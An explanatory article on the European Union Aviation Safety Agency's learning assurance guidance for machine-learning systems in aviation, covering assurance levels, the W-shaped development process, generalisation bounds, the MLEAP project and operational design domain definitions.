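# Learning assurance at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and coloured zones for grading risk around a model's trained domain

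## Why did aviation need a new way to approve systems that learn?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the European Union. Since 2018 it has been working out how to approve aviation systems that contain a trained model, meaning a program whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by an engineer. Its main proposal is learning assurance, currently defined in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which was published in March 2024 as the second issue of a "concept paper". Learning assurance means planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained part of the system must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with inputs that were not in its training data, and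 stay reliable under disturbance.

Learning assurance ties confidence in a system to a declared set of operating conditions, called the operational design domain, which might include ranges of light, weather and altitude. Evidence gathered inside those conditions may not hold outside them. A related idea grades a system's operation in four colours by how close it is to the domain, from green well inside, through yellow and orange, to red far outside. Both ideas address a difficulty in the way aviation has long approved software.

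### Severity, probability and assurance

Engineers begin the safety assessment of a large aeroplane by listing the possible failure conditions and sorting them by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, a revision of the certification specifications for large aeroplanes, contains the severity classes and probabilities below. The letters in the last column are the matching levels of rigour for software.

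| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
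| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No requirement | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough historical calculation. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. A new design should therefore have no more than one such system-caused accident in ten million hours. The guidance then assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion flight hours. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic condition.

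Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break. A design mistake is different because it is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the wrong circumstances arise. Engineers used to catch such mistakes through exhaustive testing, and they still can for simple equipment. For complex systems, EASA accepts that this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The accepted substitute is development assurance, a disciplined process with evidence at each step, which gives confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The process must be more rigorous when the system could contribute to more severe failures.

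Airborne software has a standard, known as ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States. It sets objectives for planning, development, verification and other activities, and describes the evidence that shows a developer has met them. EASA recognises the standard as an acceptable means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), its guidance on airborne software. In aviation law, that phrase means a developer may choose another route, but has to show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for it.

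The process relies on traceability. Links run in both directions between each written requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow them to find a requirement that nobody implemented, or code that no requirement called for.

### A camera that finds a runway

Suppose a company wants a camera to find the runway during an approach and report its position to the pilot. With conventional software, its engineers would write requirements for accuracy and range, break them down into rules about edges, brightness and geometry, and turn each rule into code. Such rules work poorly when there is glare, worn paint or a runway that resembles a nearby motorway. The company may prefer a neural network, a large arrangement of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights.

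Programmers don't set a neural network's weights by hand. In supervised learning, the most common method, people mark the runway in many images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's output comes close to the marks. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes this mathematically. A true function *f* maps inputs *X* (here images) to outputs *Y* (here runway positions), but it is too complex for anyone to program directly. Training approximates *f* with a function *f̂*, using pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*) + *δ*), where *δ* is the small error from measuring or labelling.

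Developers use the training images to set the model's weights. They use a separate validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, and a separate test set to measure the finished model. Good test results are evidence of generalisation, the ability to perform well on inputs not used in training. But the test score is a poor guide to performance in service if the images there follow a different distribution, meaning that some kinds of image appear more or less often than in the test set.

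A requirement such as "find the runway in low sun" can't be traced to a particular line of code or weight in this system. The code that runs the network is short, and engineers can trace and check it in the ordinary way, but showing that it multiplies correctly doesn't show that the weights are right. Test coverage, which conventionally measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, also loses most of its meaning, because with many networks a single image exercises nearly all of the code.

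EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) describes the same problem in general terms. A trained system's behaviour comes from its data set and learning process, which makes it hard to trace that behaviour back to higher-level requirements. The roadmap also explains that a network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same output. However, engineers cannot easily predict the output for a new image, and a change too small for a person to notice can sometimes alter it. In one of the roadmap's examples, a network distinguished wolves from dogs fairly accurately by detecting snow in the background. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this flaw if the wolves in the test pictures also stood in snow.

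More testing alone would not solve the company's problem. Suppose it draws a million images at random from real operation and the network makes no error on any of them. By standard statistics, this supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about three in a million images. Errors per image are not the same as failures per flight hour, but three in a million is still far above one in a billion. The claim also holds only for the conditions that produced the images. A million clear-weather images of dry runways would not support any estimate of the error rate on snow-covered runways. This is why the operating domain is so important in the scheme that EASA went on to build.

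In its 2020 roadmap, EASA held that the basic safety requirement for large aeroplanes, with its severity classes and probabilities, could remain valid for systems with trained models if someone developed new means of showing compliance. EASA wrote that existing methods could not address the lower layers of design that depend on learning, and called for a "brand new" paradigm. By 2024 it had softened this to "significant adaptations or changes" and was presenting learning assurance as an extension of development assurance. The later wording seems more accurate, since so much of the old process still applies around the model.

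### From roadmap to guidance

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published Roadmap 1.0 in February 2020. From July 2019 to March 2020, it also ran a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing autonomous flight software. The study used a visual landing guidance system as its example, essentially the runway camera described above. It outlined the steps for developing a trained model, called the W-shaped process after the shape of its diagram. EASA called the resulting report "a first major step" in defining learning assurance.

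The partners' second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a camera system that detects other aircraft. According to Cima and colleagues, the project aimed to work out how a model keeps its properties when developers move it onto aircraft hardware, what explanations of its output can contribute, and how a safety assessment should treat inputs unlike the training data.

So the regulator worked out much of its approach with a company that wanted such systems approved. Six of the second report's thirteen named authors came from EASA, and one of them, Guillaume Soudain, is also the named author of both issues of the concept paper. One practical reason for working so closely was that EASA's staff do not develop AI themselves. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) acknowledges this and lists "the knowledge asymmetry with industry" among the problems EASA has to overcome.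 The joint report carries a disclaimer that nothing in it creates any expectation of future certification. Still, much of the early thinking came from work on two camera systems from one firm. Cima and colleagues report that others have since tried the W-shaped process successfully on different aviation applications.

EASA published a consultation draft of its first concept paper in April 2021 and the final version, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, that December. It released Roadmap 2.0 in May 2023 and Issue 2 of the concept paper in March 2024.

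The new roadmap widened the programme beyond machine learning to include systems built on explicit logic and stored knowledge. One reason was that some applicants had returned to these techniques under pressure from aviation's safety standards, which suggests they were finding it hard to make the case for a trained model. In 2020, the industry plans known to EASA pointed to autonomous commercial air transport from about 2035, but three years later the expected date was after 2050. EASA planned to amend the roadmap every year, but in August 2026 its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* web page still presented version 2.0. The agency made its first formal rule proposal on AI in 2025.

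### Building blocks and AI Levels

Learning assurance is one part of a larger framework for trustworthy AI, which EASA divides into four building blocks. In the form that EASA gave them in Issue 2, they are:

- **AI trustworthiness analysis.** The developer describes the application, its users and its operating conditions, and assesses safety, information security and ethics. Every application needs this analysis in full.
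- **AI assurance.** This block contains learning assurance, explanations of the model for engineers and investigators, and the recording of data for safety monitoring and accident investigation.
- **Human factors for AI.** Pilots, controllers and other users need explanations they can act on, at the right moment, and a workable division of tasks with the system.
- **AI safety risk mitigation.** Developers may not be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective, so they may have to deal with the remaining risk by other means.

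The 2020 roadmap had separate blocks for learning assurance and explainability. EASA later split explainability into the needs of engineers and those of users. The mitigation block matters for any scheme that reacts to a system's position relative to its domain, because the measures EASA had in mind included monitoring a model's output and switching to a conventional backup.

EASA also sorts applications into three AI Levels by how much authority the system has. At Level 1, a person makes the decisions and carries them out, helped by information (Level 1A) or by support in choosing what to do (1B). At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, but a person oversees everything and can override it at any time. The division of tasks follows a preset pattern at Level 2A and can change during operation at 2B. At Level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act, with a person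 monitoring remotely (3A) or no user involved (3B). The runway camera would be Level 1 if it only drew an outline on the pilot's display, and Level 2 if it could steer the approach under the pilot's supervision.

An AI Level, which describes who is in charge, is easy to confuse with an assurance level, which depends on how bad a failure could be. A display that only advises a pilot can still contribute to a serious accident if its advice is wrong and the pilot believes it. Under EASA's Roadmap 2.0, the two levels together determine how much of the guidance applies.

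### The standing and limits of Issue 2

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper is meant to help applicants prepare until formal rules exist. It ranks below the documents on which aviation approval normally rests, because it is neither law nor a recognised means of compliance like the one for conventional software. In it, EASA sets out objectives it expects to require, with "anticipated" ways of meeting them where available, and warns that following the text does not guarantee approval. EASA can still refer to the material in individual certification projects, and by 2023 it was already applying its concept papers to projects through special conditions.

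Issue 2 covers only AI Levels 1 and 2. It applies to supervised learning and to unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, but not to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error in an environment. The model must also be frozen at approval, which rules out models that keep learning in service. EASA explained in 2020 that assurance for software that keeps changing is incompatible with current certification processes. However, a frozen model does not adapt when airports, sensors or traffic change, so its training data may resemble its surroundings less and less.

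EASA's strictest limit is on how critical a system can be. At first, it will not accept supervised-learning applications whose AI/ML constituent (the bounded group of hardware and software that contains the model) includes items at assurance level A or B, the two highest for airborne equipment. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D. EASA says this is because operational experience is limited and there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The gaps are wider for unsupervised learning and include the mathematical bounds on how well a model generalises.

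In conventional systems, a developer can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one item because of the architecture around it, such as an independent second item. EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside an AI/ML constituent. A runway camera whose error could by itself destroy the aircraft would need level A, which EASA does not currently accept for AI/ML, however well the camera scores in tests. EASA says it will revisit the restriction on reductions as experience with the technology grows.

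## What does learning assurance ask a developer to show?

Engineers often picture the development of an aviation system as a V. They work down the left side, from requirements for the whole aircraft to the detailed design of each part, and then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA keeps the V for conventional parts and adds a W-shaped process for the AI/ML constituent, the group of items that contains the trained model. The W is two Vs side by side. In the first, the developer prepares data, trains a model and tests it. In the second, the developer moves the model onto aircraft hardware and tests it again.

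W-shaped processes predate EASA's use of them. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) traces them to software engineers who wanted to start testing during development rather than after it. EASA's version also lets developers repeat steps, because they often need to collect more data or change the training when results are poor.

Each step has numbered objectives, labelled DA for development assurance, DM for data management, LM for learning management and IMP for implementation. The numbers in the table come from Issue 2 of the concept paper and may change, because EASA invited comments on a proposed Issue 3 until 12 August 2026.

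| Step | Objectives | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | DA-01 to DA-09 | A plan, reviewed requirements and a declared operational design domain (ODD) |
| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | Separate training, validation and test sets, with records of their origin and quality |
| Preparation for learning | LM-01 to LM-04 | A model design, training requirements and a bound on generalisation |
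| Training | LM-05 to LM-07 | Training records and results on the validation set |
| Verification of the trained model | LM-08 to LM-15 | Test results for performance, stability and robustness |
| Implementation | IMP-01 to IMP-05 | An account of every change needed to run the model on aircraft hardware |
| Verification of the model on the aircraft's hardware | IMP-06 to IMP-11 | Repeated tests, and a comparison with the original model |
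| Independent checks | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 | Confirmation that the data and tests were adequate |
| Verification of requirements | DA-10 | A result for every requirement |

### Requirements and data

For the camera that finds a runway, the company first writes a plan for the whole process (DA-01). It then records what the constituent must do (DA-02), including its accuracy, its links to other systems, its protection against tampering and the data it must record in flight. The company also writes requirements for monitoring the operating conditions and detecting unfamiliar images, so that these functions are part of the design from the start. DA-03 covers the parameters of the ODD, such as light and visibility, which the company traces to the conditions declared for the whole system.

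The process departs most clearly from conventional software development at DA-04, where the company writes requirements for its data instead of detailed rules about edges and brightness. These requirements cover how accurate the runway marks must be, how to establish where an image came from, how well the collection must cover the ODD, and how separate the training and test images must be. Specialists then review the requirements (DA-07). Later work may add new ones, such as a limit on blur that emerges only once training has begun. The company has to pass these "derived" requirements back to the safety assessment (DA-08 and DA-09), because a limit that looks purely technical may affect when a pilot can rely on the camera.

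Next, the company collects images that match the ODD (DM-01), labels them (DM-02), cleans and formats them (DM-03 and DM-04) and divides them into training, validation and test sets (DM-06). It must be able to trace every data set to its source and repeat each operation. The company checks the data throughout (DM-07), and EASA lists errors to look for. The camera that collected the images may differ from the one on the aircraft, or all the images may come from a single source. Annotators may mark the runway wrongly. Engineers may delete unusual images as faulty when the images show real conditions. For example, if they remove every image blurred by vibration, the model will not have been trained on the blur that occurs in flight.

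The data set must also cover the whole ODD (completeness) and contain each kind of image about as often as the camera will capture it in service (representativeness).

For safety-related applications, the test set may not share any data point with the training or validation sets, although EASA expects to relax this rule at low criticality. Taken literally, the rule is easy to satisfy with video, since neighbouring frames are different images even when they look the same. Assigning each flight or airport to only one set would separate the data more meaningfully. The test images should ideally be real, with synthetic ones added where needed, for instance at the edge of what the aircraft can safely do.

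### Training the model and testing it

Before training begins, the company describes the design of its model (LM-01) and sets requirements for the training (LM-02). These include the learning algorithm, the results it expects on each data set, and the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. The company has to explain how the loss function relates to its measures of performance, because a model could keep improving on the loss function and still misplace the end of the runway.

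During training, the company records how the error falls and how the model performs on the validation set (LM-05). It also has to balance bias and variance (LM-07). A model with high bias is too simple to capture the pattern, so it makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. One with high variance is so flexible that a slightly different set of training images would produce a noticeably different model. The company needs evidence that it could repeat the training and get a comparable result.

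The developer uses the test set only after training is complete. It measures the model's performance on that set (LM-09) and tests the model against the written requirements (LM-10). If the results are poor, the developer can collect more data or change the training, but EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set and require a new one. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test are in effect training it on that test.

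The company must also examine whether small disturbances in training, such as a few wrong labels or different random starting weights, would make the learning algorithm produce a very different model (LM-11). For the finished model, EASA distinguishes stability under ordinary variation, such as sensor noise (LM-12), from robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13). Stability has to hold across the whole ODD. The robustness tests include snow and fog, images unlike the training data, and "adversarial" images that someone has chosen or altered to provoke an error.

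Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. EASA allows this if the developer assesses, among other things, whether the old and new ODDs are compatible (RU-01, from a separate series on reuse). A developer who uses a ready-made commercial model still needs their own test set, but can rely on the supplier's documentation for several of the objectives about training. If the documentation is insufficient, the developer has to meet those objectives themselves, which may be hard without the original training data.

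### Moving the model onto the aircraft

Developers usually train a model on large computers, and the aircraft's computer may be much smaller. The version that runs on the aircraft is the inference model. To produce it, engineers freeze the weights, remove the parts needed only for training and may switch to simpler arithmetic. They must identify every change and show that the model still behaves the same within an agreed tolerance (IMP-04). A change that alters the model's behaviour, such as pruning some of the weights, must go back through the verification of learning (LM-06).

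By now the model is a fixed program, so much of the remaining work is ordinary development assurance for software and electronic hardware (IMP-05). Graphics processors, which developers commonly use to run neural networks, are an exception. According to EASA, existing guidance does not account for interference between their internal processes or for their unpredictable timing.

The company then confirms that the inference model has kept the properties of the trained one (IMP-06), measures it on the same test set (IMP-08) and repeats the stability and robustness tests (IMP-09 and IMP-10). It also tests the complete constituent on the intended hardware, and again inside its subsystem, connected to the sensors (IMP-11).

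The company then carries out checks that EASA calls "verification of verification". It reconsiders whether it defined the ODD well and whether the test set covers it (DM-08). It also checks that its tests of the trained model and of the complete constituent were correct and sufficient (LM-16 and IMP-12), including by evaluating performance for every pair of ODD parameters. These checks serve some of the same purposes as code coverage in conventional software. Finally, the company verifies each requirement it wrote at the start (DA-10).

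### The generalisation gap

This testing uses a limited number of images, but a safety assessment depends on how well the results hold in service. A model usually does better on its training images than on new ones. EASA calls the average error on the training data the in-sample error, *E*ᵢₙ, and the expected error in operation the out-of-sample error, *E*ₒᵤₜ. The generalisation gap is the difference between them, |*E*ₒᵤₜ − *E*ᵢₙ|. The developer can't measure *E*ₒᵤₜ before the system enters service, so LM-04 requires the developer to put a numerical limit on the gap.

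Such a limit always comes with a probability:

P(gap < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*

Here *ε* is the largest gap the developer allows for, and *δ* is the chance that an unlucky choice of data makes the gap exceed that limit.

One way to find a limit uses the complexity of the model. EASA gives a formula based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, *d*, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a type of model could fit perfectly even if their labels were random. With *N* training examples, the formula is:

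gap < √[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

Suppose *d* is one million, which is modest for a network that processes images. With a million training images, the formula gives a limit of about 0.83, which is nearly useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images. EASA accepts that for large models these limits are often too wide to use without an unreasonable amount of training data, but it does not rule out better ones in future.

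The alternative is to work from the test set. Once the model is fixed, the company scores it on *n* new images, counting 0 when the camera finds the runway accurately and 1 when it does not. The average score is the test error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far this average is likely to be from the model's true error rate on images of the same kind:

P(|gap| > *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²)

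In this case the gap is the difference between the test error and the true error rate. For 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.01, so *n* = ln(200) / (2*ε*²). A margin of 0.01, or one percentage point, requires about 26,500 images. A margin of 0.0001 is a hundred times smaller and requires ten thousand times as many images, about 265 million. The formula does not depend on the size of the model, so a large network requires no more test images than a small one.

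Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative limits because it holds for any error rate. Other methods give narrower limits when errors are rare, as in the earlier calculation for a million images without an error. Even with that method, showing that the error rate is below one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion error-free images.

The calculation also depends on conditions that are easy to break. The images must be independent, but a camera taking 30 frames a second collects 26,500 images in less than 15 minutes, and they might all show the same runway in the same weather. Such a video contains far fewer independent samples than frames.

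Above all, the bound holds only for images drawn from the same distribution as the test set. Suppose the camera fails on 20% of images with low sun and 0.1% of all others. If low sun appears in 1% of the test images, the overall error is about 0.3%. At an airport where it appears in 30% of images, the error would be about 6%, far outside a margin of one percentage point. This can happen with the same camera and the same calculation, even if low sun is within the declared ODD. Adding test images from the original mixture would only make the 0.3% estimate more precise.

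### From the bound to the safety assessment

Engineers assessing a conventional system calculate failure probabilities for its hardware but not for its software, where they rely on development assurance instead. When the assessment of a trained model needs numbers, EASA expects a cautious estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur, based on the model's measured performance in tests.

For the runway camera, one failure might be a reported position more than ten metres from the true one. Suppose this happens on 0.2% of 26,500 independent test images. Adding the margin of one percentage point from LM-04 gives 1.2%, so most of the figure comes from the limited amount of testing rather than observed errors. The company would then work out how much the rest of the constituent reduces the failure rate, perhaps by rejecting sudden jumps in position. The reduction may be small if the camera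 makes the same mistake for many frames in a row. EASA similarly warns that duplicating components helps as much as expected only if their errors are uncorrelated.

If the figure is too high, the company can look for a tighter bound, constrain the training or change the system's design. Because the bound applies only to the average error, EASA also asks the company to study the cases with unusually large errors and check whether they cluster in part of the ODD. If they do, the company might restrict the camera's use in those conditions. EASA says that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is still challenging and needs further investigation.

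The bound's practical importance depends on the assurance level. EASA leaves LM-04 to the applicant's discretion at level D and does not yet accept levels A and B, so it currently firmly expects the bound only for airborne items at level C. Level C corresponds to major failures, for which the acceptable probability is about one in 100,000 per flight hour. Even if this were treated as a rate per image, a margin that small would require about 26.5 billion independent images under Hoeffding's inequality.

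### MLEAP's experiments

EASA left many of the methods for meeting these objectives to research, especially the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP). The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of about €1.46 million, according to EASA's fact sheet *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. The consortium that carried it out consisted of Airbus Protect (a risk management subsidiary of Airbus), LNE (the French national metrology and testing laboratory) and Numalis (which makes software for checking neural networks). The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the consortium's opinion and does not bind EASA.

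The consortium studied three aviation applications. The first was a speech recognition system for air traffic control, which was meant to get no more than 10% of words wrong despite background noise, fast speech and accents that included French and Chinese. The second was an aircraft inspection system that had to find dents and lightning damage in images, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in which a neural network was meant to reproduce a set of large lookup tables completely.

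These percentages were targets, not results, and they leave out much that matters for safety. A 10% word error rate counts a misheard greeting and a misheard altitude equally. The consortium raises a similar problem with 95% accuracy, which doesn't show how the errors in the other 5% are distributed.

The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence how complete and representative data is, and reviewed more than 80 references. It tried the most promising methods on small data sets, then on larger ones, and then on the aviation applications. No single method was enough. Most had not been designed to measure these two properties, and none could isolate even some of the factors, so experts still had to interpret the results. Methods were reasonably well developed for classification systems but much less so for transcription, and the experiments on numerical representations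 of speech gave no useful results.

The consortium also found that completeness and representativeness conflict. A model needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them properly, but adding them makes the data less like real operation. Likewise, if a company adds snow to its test images, the overall error no longer estimates the error in service. The company could report the error for each condition separately, or weight the results by how often each condition occurs, but weighting requires knowing those frequencies.

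For networks of moderate size, the consortium obtained precise bounds on generalisation, which gave it confidence that the behaviour seen in testing would continue. The bounds were inconclusive for deep neural networks, which have many layers and are the usual choice for images. The consortium also warns that some measures of complexity correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could choose the worse model. Two attempts to deal with unbalanced data for ACAS Xu did not clearly improve generalisation.

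The consortium compared three approaches to showing that a model is stable and robust. Statistical methods measure performance over many test cases. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a model has a certain property. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement, and the consortium suggests them mainly for low-criticality applications. Formal methods offer the strongest guarantees, but with current technology most of the proofs are local. An engineer might prove that no small change in brightness could move the reported runway by more than a metre in one particular image, but the proof would not cover other images. Proofs that cover the whole range of inputs are possible only when a model has few enough inputs.

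The consortium recommends combining the approaches, which seems sensible because they have different weaknesses. It also reports that formal methods were useful in several applications. Numalis has a commercial interest in that finding, since its main product uses one of the formal methods studied, but the report openly describes the limits of these methods.

### Objectives that developers may be unable to meet

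In *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components*, De Grancey, Gerchinovitz, Alecu and colleagues (2024) tried to apply EASA's objectives to a fairly simple case, a neural network that imitates the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, which is a standard mathematical model of the Earth's magnetic field. They welcomed the effort to give certification a structure, but found ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and very limited theoretical guarantees.

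These findings are more worrying because the task is simple. The standard model can supply the right answer for any place and date it covers, so a developer can produce as many correctly labelled examples as the computing budget allows. A company with a runway camera has to collect and label real images, and it can't list every possible scene.

Issue 2 of the concept paper contains at least one ambiguity of the kind they describe, because it uses "variance" for two different quantities. Under LM-07, variance refers to how much a type of model depends on its particular training data, and EASA suggests estimating it by repeatedly resampling the data. Under LM-08, EASA measures variance as the spread of the model's errors on its training set. A model could have a low value for one and a high value for the other.

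*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* puts the criticism more strongly. It accepts the general process but says that developers can verify some objectives only empirically and others not at all. Much of aviation safety rests on testing, and EASA itself accepts a generalisation bound based on test data, so relying on empirical evidence is not necessarily a fault. The difficulty is the amount of testing that rare failures require. An objective that nobody can verify is a more serious problem, because it must either block approval or become a formality. Stability across the whole ODD may be such an objective for image-based systems, if "the whole ODD" means every possible image and most proofs cover only images close to a given one. Developers can run test cases spread across the ODD, but these provide weaker evidence than a proof.

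EASA concedes that current technology may not be good enough for some of its objectives, which are meant to prepare for later systems. In the meantime, it relies on its criticality limits and on mitigating the remaining risk.

Under SRM-01, the developer decides whether that risk calls for extra protection. The need is greater when the evidence for learning assurance or explainability is incomplete, or when the system has more authority or a more critical function. The developer also considers relevant experience in service. Under SRM-02, the developer provides the protection, either with the output monitor and conventional backup or by letting the pilot switch the function off. The protection itself has to go through the safety assessment, and it may need to be independent of the trained model. It cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in the work on information security and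 ethics.

This is a reasonable response for an advisory runway display, since a pilot who loses it can use other instruments or abandon the approach. It is less convincing where the trained model does something no conventional system can, because there may be no adequate backup. Deciding how much protection is enough is also difficult in practice. EASA wants it to be in proportion to the remaining risk, but when a generalisation bound is inconclusive, the developer has no reliable figure for that risk.

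## How is the operational design domain defined, and how is its coverage checked?

If a developer leaves something out of the declared operating conditions, good test results can be misleading. EASA has developers declare these conditions in two stages. They first describe the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the whole AI-based system should work, and then refine it into the operational design domain (ODD), the more detailed conditions for which they design the AI/ML constituent.

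### From the OD to the ODD

The company with the runway camera starts by writing a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system, from their point of view (CO-04). This document includes the OD, which might cover the airports, approach angles, hours and weather in which pilots may use the camera. The company must also describe scenarios in which the system works badly. Aviation engineers have long recorded operating conditions, but EASA considers the usual practice too informal for systems that learn from data.

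Next, the company turns the OD into parameters for the constituent and traces each one back to the OD where it can (DA-03). Some parameters have no counterpart in the OD because they concern only the sensor, such as image brightness, contrast and the blur caused by vibration. The ODD also includes the distribution of each parameter, so the company has to state the range of sun angles and how often the sun is low.

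Parameters can also depend on one another. The camera might need only one kilometre of visibility when the aircraft is close to the runway, but five kilometres when it is further away. A list of separate ranges can't express this because it describes a box containing every combination of the listed values, and the real domain is usually an irregular region inside that box.

An ODD range is usually narrower than the matching OD range. Suppose the company wants pilots to use the system in visibility down to 800 metres, but the model is accurate enough only down to 1,500 metres. The company can limit the ODD to 1,500 metres, as long as another part of the system takes over below that or withholds the runway position. In exceptional cases, EASA lets an ODD range exceed the OD range because this can improve the model. If pilots will fly approaches of 2.5 to 3.5 degrees, the company might train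 on 2 to 4 degrees so that the steepest permitted approach is not at the edge of the training data.

EASA suggests that developers could stop revising the ODD once the model meets its performance requirements. This is risky because a company that keeps excluding the conditions in which its model fails will eventually get almost any model to pass. Tracing the ODD back to the OD at least shows how much of the intended use the company has excluded.

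Specialists in both the wider system and the constituent then review the parameters, ranges and dependencies (DA-07). They also review conditions the company has defined in words, such as season or type of weather. The review relies on their judgement because no calculation can show that a list of parameters is complete.

### Data inside, outside and at the boundary

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) classifies data by where it lies relative to an ODD. The categories came from a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, and EASA uses the same names.

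The example is a model used during take-off, with two operating parameters, altitude and Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound). The constituent's operational design domain (ODD) runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model, so the model has its own smaller ODD, which starts at 0 feet. The table sorts data relative to this smaller domain.

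| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at the end of its range | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at the ends of their ranges | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner that the intended use excludes, and so outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
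| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
| Inlier | Wrong data that appears to be inside the ODD | An altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Data inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing from its definition | A normal altitude and Mach number in unusually warm air |

The category depends on which ODD one uses. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the constituent, which must handle it without passing it to the model. Outliers can also expose mistakes in the requirements. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so the developer has to exclude them or raise the limit, for example to Mach 0.5.

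Novelties are harder to deal with. In the example, the developer left out air temperature, and a given airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number in warm air. The model therefore responds to an aircraft at Mach 0.3 as if it were at Mach 0.225. (The figures exaggerate the effect, since the absolute temperature would have to rise by nearly 80% to cause a change that large.) Kaakai and colleagues point out that a runtime monitor may be unable to detect novelties. A developer who knew what to look for would already have included it as a parameter. Inliers are also hard to detect, although comparing independent sensors can help.

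EASA defines an edge case as a rare value of one parameter and a corner case as a combination of rare values of at least two, whereas Kaakai and colleagues require the values to be extreme. Twilight is in the middle of the range between day and night, but it is short, so it could be an edge case under EASA's definition and nominal under Kaakai's. Take-offs at sea level are at the end of the altitude range but very common, so the reverse could apply to them. A developer who tests only the ends of each range would miss the rare values in between.

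An outlier falls outside the range of at least one ODD parameter, whereas an out-of-distribution (OoD) input comes from a different distribution from the training data. An image of a runway beside a large solar farm could be within every declared range and still be unlike anything in the training set.

### An ODD for a collision-avoidance system

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked through the process for PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice that would otherwise take up too much memory on an aircraft's computer.

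The team first wrote a concept of operations. From it they derived the OD, a table that groups conditions into fixed surroundings, environment and moving objects, and marks each condition as included or excluded. The OD includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and climb or descent rates up to 5,000 feet per minute, but excludes adverse weather. The team then divided the system into functions and identified those that neural networks would perform. One constituent gives advice on climbing and descending and another on turning, so each needed its own ODD.

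To produce the ODDs, the team considered which conditions matter to each constituent and in what form it receives the information. The vertical constituent requires only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not the aircraft's altitude itself. The range of this new parameter follows from the OD. Two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each will close a gap of 10,000 feet in the system's 60-second look-ahead time, so the range is −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

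The team also considered sensor errors, examined an existing data set and drew a diagram of everything involved in an encounter, looking for missing parameters. From the diagram they added the pilot's reaction time, which they set to zero seconds, following earlier research. They also assumed that GPS has no error. Real pilots take time to react, so strictly speaking no real flight would fall inside the ODD as written. These values may be acceptable in a demonstration, but they make the ODD unrealistic despite its detail.

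The team counts 16 attributes in the ODD for the horizontal constituent, and six in the one that the MLEAP consortium wrote for a similar system. One of the added attributes is aircraft type. Without it, the data could include encounters with helicopters, which the system was not designed for.

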